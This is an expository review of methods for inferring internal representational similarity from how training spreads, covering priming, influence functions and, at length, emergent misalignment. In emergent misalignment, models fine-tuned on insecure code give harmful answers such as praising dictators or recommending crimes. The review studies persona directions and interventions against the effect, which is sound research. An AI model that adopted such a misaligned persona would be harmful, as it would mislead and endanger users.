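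Fort and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, which are arranged in groups of five related ones. They gave the network the category labels but not the groups. Stiffness was highest within a category, but it was also higher between related categories than between unrelated ones, and it roughly separated living from non-living things. Stiffness therefore reflected structure that the network had learned without labels for it.

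As the networks overfitted their training data, stiffness fell to zero, even between images of the same category. A network may still have represented two shoes as alike, however. Charpiat and colleagues point out that when labels contain errors, the errors that remain at the end of training point in random directions, which makes gradients of the error random too. Gradients of the output don't have this problem, so they are a better basis for inferring internal similarity.

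Stiffness also fell as images became less similar in their pixels. It reached zero at a shorter distance when the learning rate was higher, even for networks with the same training error. As in He and Su's first test, these are distances between the images themselves.

### Priming a language model

Psycholinguists have used an effect called structural or syntactic priming to find out which sentences a person represents as alike. Someone who has just read "The boy threw the ball to the dog" expects the next description of a transfer to have the same form, such as "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" rather than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". The two sentences about the lawyer differ only in structure, so expecting one more than the other suggests that the reader's mind represents structure.

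In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) applied the idea to LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. They took a trained language model, briefly trained it further on sentences with one structure, and measured how its surprisal on other sentences changed. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word, averaged here over the sentence. The drop in surprisal after this further training is the adaptation effect.

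They compared seven structures. Five contain a relative clause, which modifies a noun, and two join a pair of verbs with "and". The table illustrates each structure and lists the small grammatical words that distinguish them.

| Structure | Example | Distinctive words |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative, unreduced | The letter that the lawyer praised surprised the judge. | that |
| Object relative, reduced | The letter the lawyer praised surprised the judge. | none |
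| Passive relative, unreduced | The letter that was praised by the lawyer surprised the judge. | that, was, by |
| Passive relative, reduced | The letter praised by the lawyer surprised the judge. | by |
| Subject relative | The lawyer that praised the letter surprised the judge. | that |
| Coordination, matched to object and passive relatives | The letter praised the lawyer and surprised the judge. | and |
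| Coordination, matched to subject relatives | The lawyer praised the letter and surprised the judge. | and |

Prasad and colleagues used 75 LSTMs with 100 to 1,600 units per layer, each trained on 2, 10 or 20 million words of text. They used templates to generate 20 sentences for each round of adaptation and 50 for each test. The adaptation and test sentences shared only grammatical words and some modifiers. The researchers varied sentence length with optional adjectives and adverbs so that a model couldn't just learn, for instance, that the third word is always "that".

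Surprisal tends to fall further for sentences that were more surprising to begin with, which could make an unusual structure look similar to everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line that predicts the fall from the initial surprisal and subtracted this part:

AE(Y | X) = A(Y | X) − β × Surp(Y)

A(Y | X) is the fall in surprisal for structure Y after adaptation to structure X, Surp(Y) is Y's initial surprisal relative to the average, and β is the slope of the line. If β is 0.2, a structure whose surprisal starts 1 unit above average and falls by 0.9 has a corrected effect of 0.7. A structure whose surprisal starts 1 unit below average and falls by only 0.6 has a larger corrected effect, 0.8.

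For all seven structures, adapting to a structure helped more with new sentences of that structure than with sentences that had the same words but a different structure. Adapting to one kind of relative clause helped more with other relative clauses than with coordination, and adapting to one kind of coordination helped more with the other kind than with relative clauses. Among object and passive relatives, adapting to one structure helped more with another when the two matched in whether they were passive or in whether they were reduced, and passivity mattered slightly more.

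Prasad and colleagues inferred a hierarchy in which sentences with the same kind of relative clause are closest together, followed by those that share passivity or reduction, then relative clauses in general, with coordination further away. They describe this as the organisation of the models' representational space, but the adaptation effect measures how learning spreads from one kind of sentence to another. They did not check the hierarchy against distances between activations.

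A control run by Prasad and colleagues weakened the evidence for the highest level of the hierarchy, relative clauses in general. They gave the same 20 sentences to untrained networks, which could pick up little more than repeated grammatical words. To compare the networks fairly, they divided the effect on sentences inside a class by the effect on sentences outside it. This ratio was higher in the trained models for sentences with the same kind of relative clause and for sentences matched in reduction, but not for relative clauses in general. Relative clauses share no grammatical word, but they suggest that the untrained networks distinguished these clauses from coordination by the absence of "and".

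Two further results fit poorly with a syntactic reading. The ratios fell as the models' training text grew from 2 to 20 million words. Prasad and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how similarly the models represented object relatives and other relative clauses and how accurately they handled agreement, such as choosing between "swims" and "swim" after "the farmer that the parents love". A correlation might be expected, because a model that represents these clauses as similar could use what it learns from common ones to handle rare ones. Either the similarity was too weak to help, or the models didn't use it for agreement.

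### Would a model without syntax pass?

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, gave the priming test to two systems that could not rely on sentence structure. One was an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of sequences of up to four words. For the other, they used the same LSTMs as before but shuffled the words of each adaptation sentence, so the models could learn from the words but not their order. The test sentences stayed in normal order.

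| Test | LSTM, normal sentences | n-gram model | LSTM, scrambled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger effect on the same structure | 7 of 7 structures | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Relative clauses help other relative clauses more than coordination | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coordination helps coordination more than relative clauses | Yes | Yes | No, reversed |
| Shared passivity and reduction increase the effect | Yes | Yes, slightly | Yes |

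Five of the n-gram model's six differences in the expected direction were statistically significant. The effects were also smaller than in the original experiment. When two structures matched in both passivity and reduction, the n-gram model's average effect was 0.610, compared with 0.572 when they matched in neither. For the scrambled sentences, the figures were 0.65 and 0.43. But Prasad and colleagues had set no minimum size for a meaningful effect, so Kodner and Gupta argue that someone who saw only the baseline results could have drawn the same conclusion about syntax.

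These effects could come from particular words and word sequences. A model that has just seen many sentences with "that the" will assign that sequence a higher probability. Scrambling removes the sequence but keeps "that", "by" and "and", which distinguish most of the seven structures. Kodner and Gupta suspect that content words also contribute, because the templates allowed only plausible combinations of nouns and verbs. Words that fit one structure may therefore be used in similar ways in ordinary text, even when the adaptation and test sentences share no content words.

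The reply refutes the claim that a larger effect on the same structure shows that a model represents syntax, but it doesn't show that the LSTMs lack syntactic representations. Neither baseline reproduced the whole pattern. The n-gram model failed one of the two comparisons between relative clauses and coordination, and the scrambled-sentence baseline failed the other. Kodner and Gupta propose that word order and word similarity together produced the LSTMs' larger effects. These results fit their proposal, but the pair did not build a single non-syntactic model that passed every test.

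We can still draw the weaker conclusion that if brief training on one set of sentences lowers a model's surprisal at another, the model treats the two sets as alike in some respect. They could be alike in grammatical structure, words, word sequences or several of these, and we can't tell which from the size of the effect alone. The effect also needn't reflect representational geometry, because the n-gram model produced much of the pattern from a table of counts, with no activations and so no such geometry.

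### Which controls would help?

Kodner and Gupta recommend routinely running non-syntactic baselines and setting a criterion that these baselines do not meet. A researcher could also use the baselines' effects to predict the LSTM's effect for each pair of structures, and treat only the remaining variation as possible evidence of syntax.

Changing the sentences would address the problem more directly. Kodner and Gupta suggest using grammatical nonsense, which would reduce the similarity between content words. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) cites some precedent for this in people, a 2017 experiment in which malformed sentences primed participants about as well as well-formed ones. Grammatical words can vary too. "The chef made some pasta for the guest" has the same structure as "The boy threw the ball to the dog", but with "for" instead of "to". Kodner and Gupta consider it impractical to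 remove every shared word, since a model needs something familiar to generalise from.

Testing priming between languages removes most shared words without this difficulty. *Towards Human Cognition* describes evidence from 2023 that structures affect text generation in similar ways across languages in multilingual models. It also describes a 2024 comparison in which transformers, the design behind current large language models, showed stronger cross-language effects than recurrent networks. These results are harder to explain by repeated words than the original LSTM results. Word-level explanations are still possible, because a multilingual model may treat "by" and its translation as nearly the same word.

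Kodner and Gupta's more radical proposal is to test models on tasks they should be able to solve only if they have syntax. Prasad and colleagues' agreement test was a step in this direction, and it found no benefit from the inferred similarity. For open models, researchers could also measure the activations for the same sentences and check whether the distances between them predict the adaptation effects, a control that neither paper used.

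### Lessons by training and lessons by prompt

Researchers can also prime a language model without training it, by placing one sentence before another in the prompt. This tests a kind of fixed-weight generalisation and is convenient for large models, but a model can generalise differently from information in a prompt than from the same information in a training step.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, start from the observation that models can generalise from a single example in a prompt and draw logical inferences that ordinary fine-tuning on the same information doesn't produce. In the reversal curse, a well-known case, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer a question that requires "B is A", although it can answer if "A is B" is in its prompt.

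If training a model on one statement doesn't change its answers about another, that is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the two as unrelated. The prompted answer shows that the model can connect them, even though the training step didn't use the connection when changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues trained models further so that later weight updates would imitate the effects of a prompt. Those updates then recovered some, and occasionally all, of the prompted performance, including improvements on reversal tasks. How far a model generalises from a new statement thus depends partly on how earlier training has prepared its weights for updates.

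### Influence functions

A researcher can approach the same problem in reverse by using an influence function to estimate which training examples are responsible for something the model already does. The exact test would be to remove one example, retrain the model and compare its outputs, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that doing this for each example usually takes too much computation.

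The estimate uses gradients instead. For an output f and a training set of N examples, the contribution of example i is approximately:

−(1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the error on example i, and H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the error gradient. The inverse H⁻¹ emphasises directions in which the error is flat, where a single example can move the weights further.

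The Hessian can reverse a ranking based on gradient similarity. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the gradient of the output is (1, 0.1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Their dot products with the output gradient are 1 and 0.1, so A looks ten times as important as B. Influence multiplies by H⁻¹ before taking the dot product, which gives 0.1 and 1 if we ignore the sign and the factor 1/N, so B looks ten times as important as A. Influence therefore measures gradient similarity after a correction for the training set as a whole. Charpiat and colleagues left the Hessian and the training error out of their own measure because they wanted it to depend only on the network.

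For neural networks, the formula does not accurately predict the effect of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammatical generalisation, explains that the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks don't have. The method instead approximates a related quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how a model would respond to an example while staying close to its current weights and predictions. The study also normalises the gradients so that a training sentence doesn't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

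Researchers have applied the method to reasoning, factual recall and other behaviour in large language models, but direct tests have given mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

*Under the Influence* (2026) evaluated influence functions on language-model pretraining under controlled conditions. Highly influential examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property under study. These may instead share another feature with the test sentence, one that tends to occur alongside that property. For example, a training sentence with a relative clause might influence a test sentence with one because both contain "that". Kodner and Gupta's objection therefore also applies here.

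### Do similar representations have similar gradients?

If gradient overlap predicts how a lesson spreads, it matters whether inputs that a large model represents as similar also have similar gradients. *GradientSpace* (2025) examined a version of this question using 500 pairs of sentences and Llama 2-7B, an open language model from Meta. It compared the sentences' embeddings, which are vectors that summarise their content, with their gradients for a small set of added weights of the kind often used in fine-tuning. The cosine between two sentences' embeddings correlated poorly with the cosine between their gradients.

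This is evidence against assuming that what a model learns from one example will carry over to whatever has a similar embedding. Activations at other layers might still match more closely. The gradients also depend on the words the model had to predict, much as stiffness depends on labels, and this may explain some of the mismatch.

A low gradient cosine is hard to interpret in a large model, because two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of only about 1/√n in size. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, compares gradients with more than 26 million entries each. Two random vectors with that many entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in size. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) reports that gradients for different dialects in speech models quickly became almost perpendicular during fine-tuning, and warns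 that values near zero are only weak evidence about the underlying structure. Real gradients are not random vectors, so a researcher needs to compare the cosine for two inputs with the cosines for pairs known to be related and unrelated.

*Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (2025) connects one kind of internal similarity to similarity in gradients. It compares examples by their attention matrices, which record how strongly a model links each part of an image with each part of a text. The paper proves that two examples with similar attention matrices at two points in training also have similar gradients in between, under certain assumptions, including that the error surface curves only slightly during fine-tuning.

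Under the theorem, internal similarity implies similar gradients, but an inference from behaviour has to go the other way. Similar gradients don't imply similar attention matrices, because the theorem doesn't rule out similar gradients for examples with very different matrices. If the gradients are far enough apart, however, the matrices must differ at one or both of the two points, so in this case a lesson can provide firmer evidence of internal difference than of internal similarity.

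## What does broad change after narrow fine-tuning show?

The early lessons on images and sentences spread mainly to inputs of the same kind. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a much broader effect when they fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes as examples. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

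The training examples were ordinary programming requests answered with flawed code, such as code that set file permissions too loosely. The answers did not mention the flaws (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*). To measure the effect, researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

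Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to these eight questions about 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. On the eight questions, the rate was around 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and under 5% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

They used two controls, secure code written for the same kind of request and the same flawed code requested as material for a security course. Requesting the flawed code for a course largely removed the broad misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the secure-code comparison on four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. The table gives average alignment scores, where higher is better.

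| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also cost Qwen3 11 points, so comparing that model only with its original self would overstate the effect of the security flaws.

The security-course control matters most for interpreting the result because it suggests that the models learned from what the flawed code implied about its author. The control's result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each version, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code with the educational framing.

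### What "related" could mean

Broad change after narrow fine-tuning may suggest that the network represents writing insecure code and praising dictators as related. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) state a strong version of this view in *Where is the Mind?*, writing that narrow fine-tuning pushes models into a coherent "evil" persona, a character with consistent traits, and that directions in activation space explain why.

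Two behaviours can be related in this way without being close together. Suppose a layer has three units, and the third tracks how reckless the speaker is. A request for code produces the activations (5, 0, 1), and a question about rulers produces (0, 5, 1). These vectors are 7.1 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.04. If training on code adds 2 to the third unit's activation for every input, the answers to both become more reckless, but the distance between the vectors is still 7.1.

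In this network, what is learned from one input carries over to the other because both use the same unit, but in another network it might carry over because the two inputs have similar activations. The harmful answers could look the same in both cases. However, a shift that is the same for all inputs should affect distant questions as much as near ones, while an effect that depends on closeness should fade with distance.

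### Is there a shared persona direction?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the methods of three groups that traced the broad change to a direction in activation space, a fixed vector along which a representation can extend more or less. Chen and colleagues ran a model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind, and took the difference between the activations as a "persona vector". Narrow fine-tuning moved models along this vector. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and found features for misaligned personas. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from the average activations of misaligned models, and found that directions from models trained on different data had cosine similarities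 mostly above 0.8.

All three groups already knew about the behaviour, and two of them took their directions from models that had acquired it. A direction chosen because it separates harmful answers from harmless ones will correlate with harm. The groups' interventions are better evidence than that correlation. Wang and colleagues could raise or lower misalignment by strengthening or weakening a persona feature, and Soligo and colleagues could do so by adding or removing their direction. Chen and colleagues found that adding a persona vector during fine-tuning kept the model from acquiring the trait, apparently because training no longer had to move the model in that direction.

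These experiments show that such directions can influence behaviour, but not that every narrow fine-tuning task involves the same one. Li and colleagues extracted directions from models trained on more varied data and compared them.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
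| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The unpopular tastes were harmless preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on them produced a direction closer to that of the bad medical advice than training on the same advice in code form did. The format of the training data therefore seems to affect the direction at least as much as its topic does.

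Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found after insecure-code training raised them to 15.3%. Drake and Eberstadt got a similar but less extreme result with Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing the direction found in a code-trained model did not reduce it.

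How similar the directions look also depends on the measure. A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it. The highest whitened cosine between two kinds of training data was 0.27, for code and medical advice. Repeated training on the same code data gave directions with whitened cosines of 0.75–0.84, so noise in the estimates can't explain the low values. The directions for different data sets appear to overlap partly but also to differ a good deal.

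### A persona subspace measured before training

Nadaf looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. The model processed each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sports), Nadaf kept the subspace spanned by the four main directions of this difference in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

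The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where random subspaces score 0.0008 and identical ones score 1. Formal and casual writing styles gave subspaces with an even higher overlap, 0.80, so high overlap between domains isn't unique to personas. But only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace.

Nadaf saved the persona subspace before training any misaligned model, then tested its effect.

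| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace of equal dimension removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona activity added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, a random vector of equal length added | 0% |

This is stronger evidence than a direction extracted from a misaligned model, because the harmful fine-tuning couldn't have created the subspace. But knowledge of the behaviour still influenced the choice of contrast, since earlier work had already linked emergent misalignment to personas.

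The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour, as a score for how well the model had learned its harmful lesson fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf points out that this score and the broad measure both use the judge's alignment ratings, so anything that makes all answers more aligned will lower both. The experiment didn't produce a model that had learned the narrow lesson without the broad change. The subspace may connect the two behaviours, or the model may be unable to play a bad character without it.

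Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of its misaligned answers, so the model probably produces them in other ways too. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller Qwen model's activations away from a persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. They suggest that training compensated by moving the model further towards the persona. Training could still use that direction, whereas Nadaf had blocked the subspace.

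### Spillover between neighbouring features

The broad change might also come from features overlapping for reasons unrelated to a character. A language model can represent more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. If the directions for "insecure code" and "harmful advice" have a cosine of 0.3, increasing activity along the first by 10 also increases it along the second by 3. Drake and Eberstadt cite a 2026 study by Minegishi and colleagues that found that the proximity of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. That result could also fit the persona account, because features of one character may lie close together too. To test this overlap explanation directly, researchers would have to separate two overlapping features without changing either, then repeat the fine-tuning.

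Nadaf tests a broader version of this idea, in which narrow fine-tuning changes weights that unrelated behaviours happen to use. For each test question, Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would raise the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. This quantity is close to the tangent kernel between the fine-tuning data and the test answers, except that the optimiser's first step uses only the sign of each entry in the training gradient.

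| Training data for the first step | Cosine with the gradient towards misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| Harmless chat | 0.023 |
| Insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.032 |

Harmless chat overlapped more with the misaligned answers than insecure code did, so most of this overlap can't be due to the lesson being harmful. Comparing the insecure code with its educational version removes the part they share. The insecure version pushed harder towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. A researcher who measured only how one harmful lesson spread would mostly have measured an effect of any fine-tuning.

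Nadaf also divided a fixed quantity of harmful data among four domains. If the model infers what kind of author it is imitating, bad advice on four topics should be stronger evidence about that author than the same amount on one. Training on the mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained updates did. But when Nadaf also counted the change in aligned answers, the mixture did worse than the added updates, and the judged answers were inconclusive. These results are weak evidence that the model makes an inference about the author.

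### Predicting the spread from distances

Li and colleagues asked whether distances in the original model could predict which prompts would get harmful answers after fine-tuning. They used 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activation vector at the last token of each prompt. They defined a prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the average vector for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model scored each answer for harm.

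The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same prompts in the original models. The harmfulness scores form a generalisation gradient when plotted against distance.

This result is evidence against a shift that is the same for all inputs. Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is unlike a general evil persona. In models that they instructed to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harm was only −0.08. But the four models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so harm can also vary strongly with distance when a model is instructed to be evil. Fine-tuning might also create a persona that the model expresses mainly on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning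 examples.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates the prediction's precision, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and reported the best layer for each model. Many other layers also showed a negative correlation, so the choice of layer didn't create the trend. For the three sets of advice data, open-ended prompts were closer to the training data, but they may also give a model more room to be harmful. This confound was largely absent for insecure code.

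The choice of similarity measure matters here too. For Google's Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance reversed the correlation. The prompts' activation vectors pointed in nearly the same direction but had very different lengths, so the Euclidean distance mostly reflected differences in length.

Li and colleagues came closest to manipulating distance by rewriting the training data, for example by turning medical advice into code while keeping its content. Across the models and data sets they tested, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. This fits the distance account, because the evaluation questions resemble requests for advice more than they resemble code. But rewriting also changes the words the model has to learn, and they didn't alter the activations directly.

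Distance did much worse at predicting the effect of small changes to the same question. Adding random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions produced average harm scores with a spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. The rank correlation between these scores and distance was between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Unlike distance, this direction can only be computed after observing the behaviour.

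### From activations to training effects

Developers would like to use internal geometry to find harmful training examples before they do damage. Chen and colleagues did this by calculating how far each example's answer differed from the model's own answer along a persona vector. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derived this screening method from influence functions. If we leave out the Hessian, the effect of a training example on a direction v is, apart from its sign:

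effect = vᵀ M g

Here g is the gradient of the example's error with respect to the activations at one layer. The matrix M describes how a weight change made for the training input alters the activations for a test input. Chen and colleagues' method replaces M with the identity matrix, which assumes that a change in one unit's activation for the training input carries over to the same unit for the test input and to no other unit.

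Suppose v is (1, 0) and g is (0, 1). The shortcut predicts no effect because v and g are perpendicular. But if the upper-right entry of M is 0.5, the actual effect is 0.5, so the example changes the persona despite pushing in a perpendicular direction.

Kowal and colleagues tested the shortcut by removing the highest-scoring examples from four data sets and retraining the model. The full calculation worked best, and the shortcuts often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. For 1,000 examples, the shortcuts took 57 or 142 seconds instead of nearly 20 minutes. Replacing M with the identity therefore works reasonably well for screening. But half of each data set was harmful by design, so a method could succeed by recognising harmful examples without predicting how far their effects would spread.

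### The same lesson with two training methods

If the breadth of the change depended only on how the original network represents its inputs, the training method wouldn't affect it. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the weight update can have.

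To measure movement towards a persona, they took models that had already become misaligned and subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. They then calculated the cosine between the resulting direction and the average change in activations after fine-tuning.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
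| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The methods moved the model in opposite directions along the persona axis, but they also produced different behaviour, so this is not a case of identical behaviour with different internal geometry. The negative cosine is not specific to insecure code, because full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona almost as much (−0.065 on average over four runs, compared with −0.073 for insecure code).

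Both methods started from the same weights, so the original distances between prompts were the same. Someone might conclude from the LoRA result alone that the model represents insecure code and harmful advice as closely related, or from the full fine-tuning result alone that it doesn't. As in the colour network, gradient similarity depends on which weights can change, so it differs between the two methods. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update can't produce a separate solution for insecure code, so training uses the existing persona as an easier one, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity for the separate solution.

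Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers, compared with about 1% for good advice. The harmfulness of the data didn't explain why misalignment rates differed between kinds of bad advice. Extreme-sports advice was rated more explicitly harmful than the medical advice but produced only 6.4% misaligned answers. The high rate at low rank didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the model, so the contrast may not apply widely.

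### How robust are the effect and its signatures?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how much researchers should infer from emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The first round of risky advice produced misalignment, and about 40 safe examples were enough to reverse much of it. A second round of risky advice had little effect.

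The immunity depended on a flaw in Rao and colleagues' data, in which the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. This undermines conclusions about lasting resistance, but not the original effect, which they reproduced. Nadaf also notes that the length difference came from the safe answers Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, not from the data used in earlier studies.

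Rao and colleagues also looked for signs of the change in the LoRA weights, because earlier work had reported a sudden turn in these weights as misalignment emerged. They compared the direction of the weight changes just before and just after each training step. They saw a spike around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the misalignment scores, and later phases had many peaks and troughs. This counts against using sudden turns in the weights as a warning sign. It doesn't test the persona accounts, because they tracked the LoRA weights and not the model's activations.

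The misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of compliance with harmful requests. A model can therefore look broadly misaligned on one set of questions and nearly normal on another.

### What the breadth alone supports

Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, with secure code as a control, supports the conclusion that learning to write insecure code changes the weights in ways that also make harmful answers more likely, for the training method and questions tested. The answers alone don't show whether the cause is a shared persona, overlapping features or short distances between prompts. Researchers needed activations to distinguish these explanations, and the most informative experiments recorded activations before training or intervened on them.

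The answers also don't show whether the relation existed before fine-tuning, which may itself bring representations closer together. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 personas. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its personas became cruder, and much of the change occurred even with the harmless secure code.

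Costa and Vicente looked for an internal counterpart to the broad change in behaviour in Qwen3-235B. They gave the model 1,000 persona descriptions and calculated the participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions) of the resulting activations. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training than in the original model, and about 3.5% lower after secure-code training. Moving every persona by the same amount in an "evil" direction would not change the ratio, so such a shift alone cannot explain the drop.

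The compression is modest, with an average difference of half a percentage point between insecure and secure code across all 94 layers. That figure comes from one training run of each kind. Costa and Vicente didn't test whether preventing the compression would prevent the misalignment. Even so, a researcher who finds two behaviours close together in a fine-tuned model shouldn't assume they were equally close before fine-tuning.

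## Can networks that behave alike differ inside?

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and activations together, so researchers can look for a link between the two changes. Networks that behave identically are a harder case because their responses give no sign of an internal difference. The rescaled colour network was one example. A pair of smaller networks shows how large such a difference can be and how much of it a lesson can reveal.

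### Two networks that add

Networks A and B each take two numbers and output their sum. Both have two hidden units and no nonlinearity. In A, each hidden unit copies one of the inputs, and the readout adds the copies. In B, the first hidden unit multiplies its input by 3, the second divides its input by 3, and readout weights of 1/3 and 3 undo the scaling.

| Input | Response of both networks | Activations in A | Activations in B |
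|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| b = (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1/3) |
| c = (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (3, 1/3) |

In A, c is at a distance of 1 from both a and b. In B, it is 1/3 from a and 3 from b. The networks give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so no query can reveal which arrangement a network has.

One small training step on c can distinguish A from B. The step's effect on the outputs at a and b depends on the tangent kernel, which for these networks is the dot product of the activations, plus the dot product of the inputs times the sum of the squared readout weights. In A, the kernel is 6 for c with itself and 3 for c with either a or b. In B, it is 27.3 for c with itself, 18.1 with a and 9.2 with b. The table gives the changes at a and b as shares of the change at c.

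| Weights that learn | Changes at a and b in A | Changes at a and b in B |
|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Both layers | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.66 and 0.34 |
| First layer only | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

When both layers learn, the lesson correctly shows that B places c closer to a than to b. But it understates the difference, because a changes only about twice as much as b, although b is nine times as far from c as a is. When only the first layer learns, the lesson spreads in the same proportions in both networks, so it again fails to reveal their difference in geometry.

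### What identical probabilities determine

A and B output a single number, which says little about two hidden units. A classifier or language model gives a probability for every category or word, and this constrains its activations much more. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of this form:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all labels y′

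Here f(x) is the vector of activations for input x at the last hidden layer, and g(y) is the vector of readout weights for label y. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens.

Earlier work had proved a theorem called linear identifiability for such models. If two models give the same probability for every label on every input, and one of them satisfies a diversity condition, then their representations f and f′ are related by f(x) = A f′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

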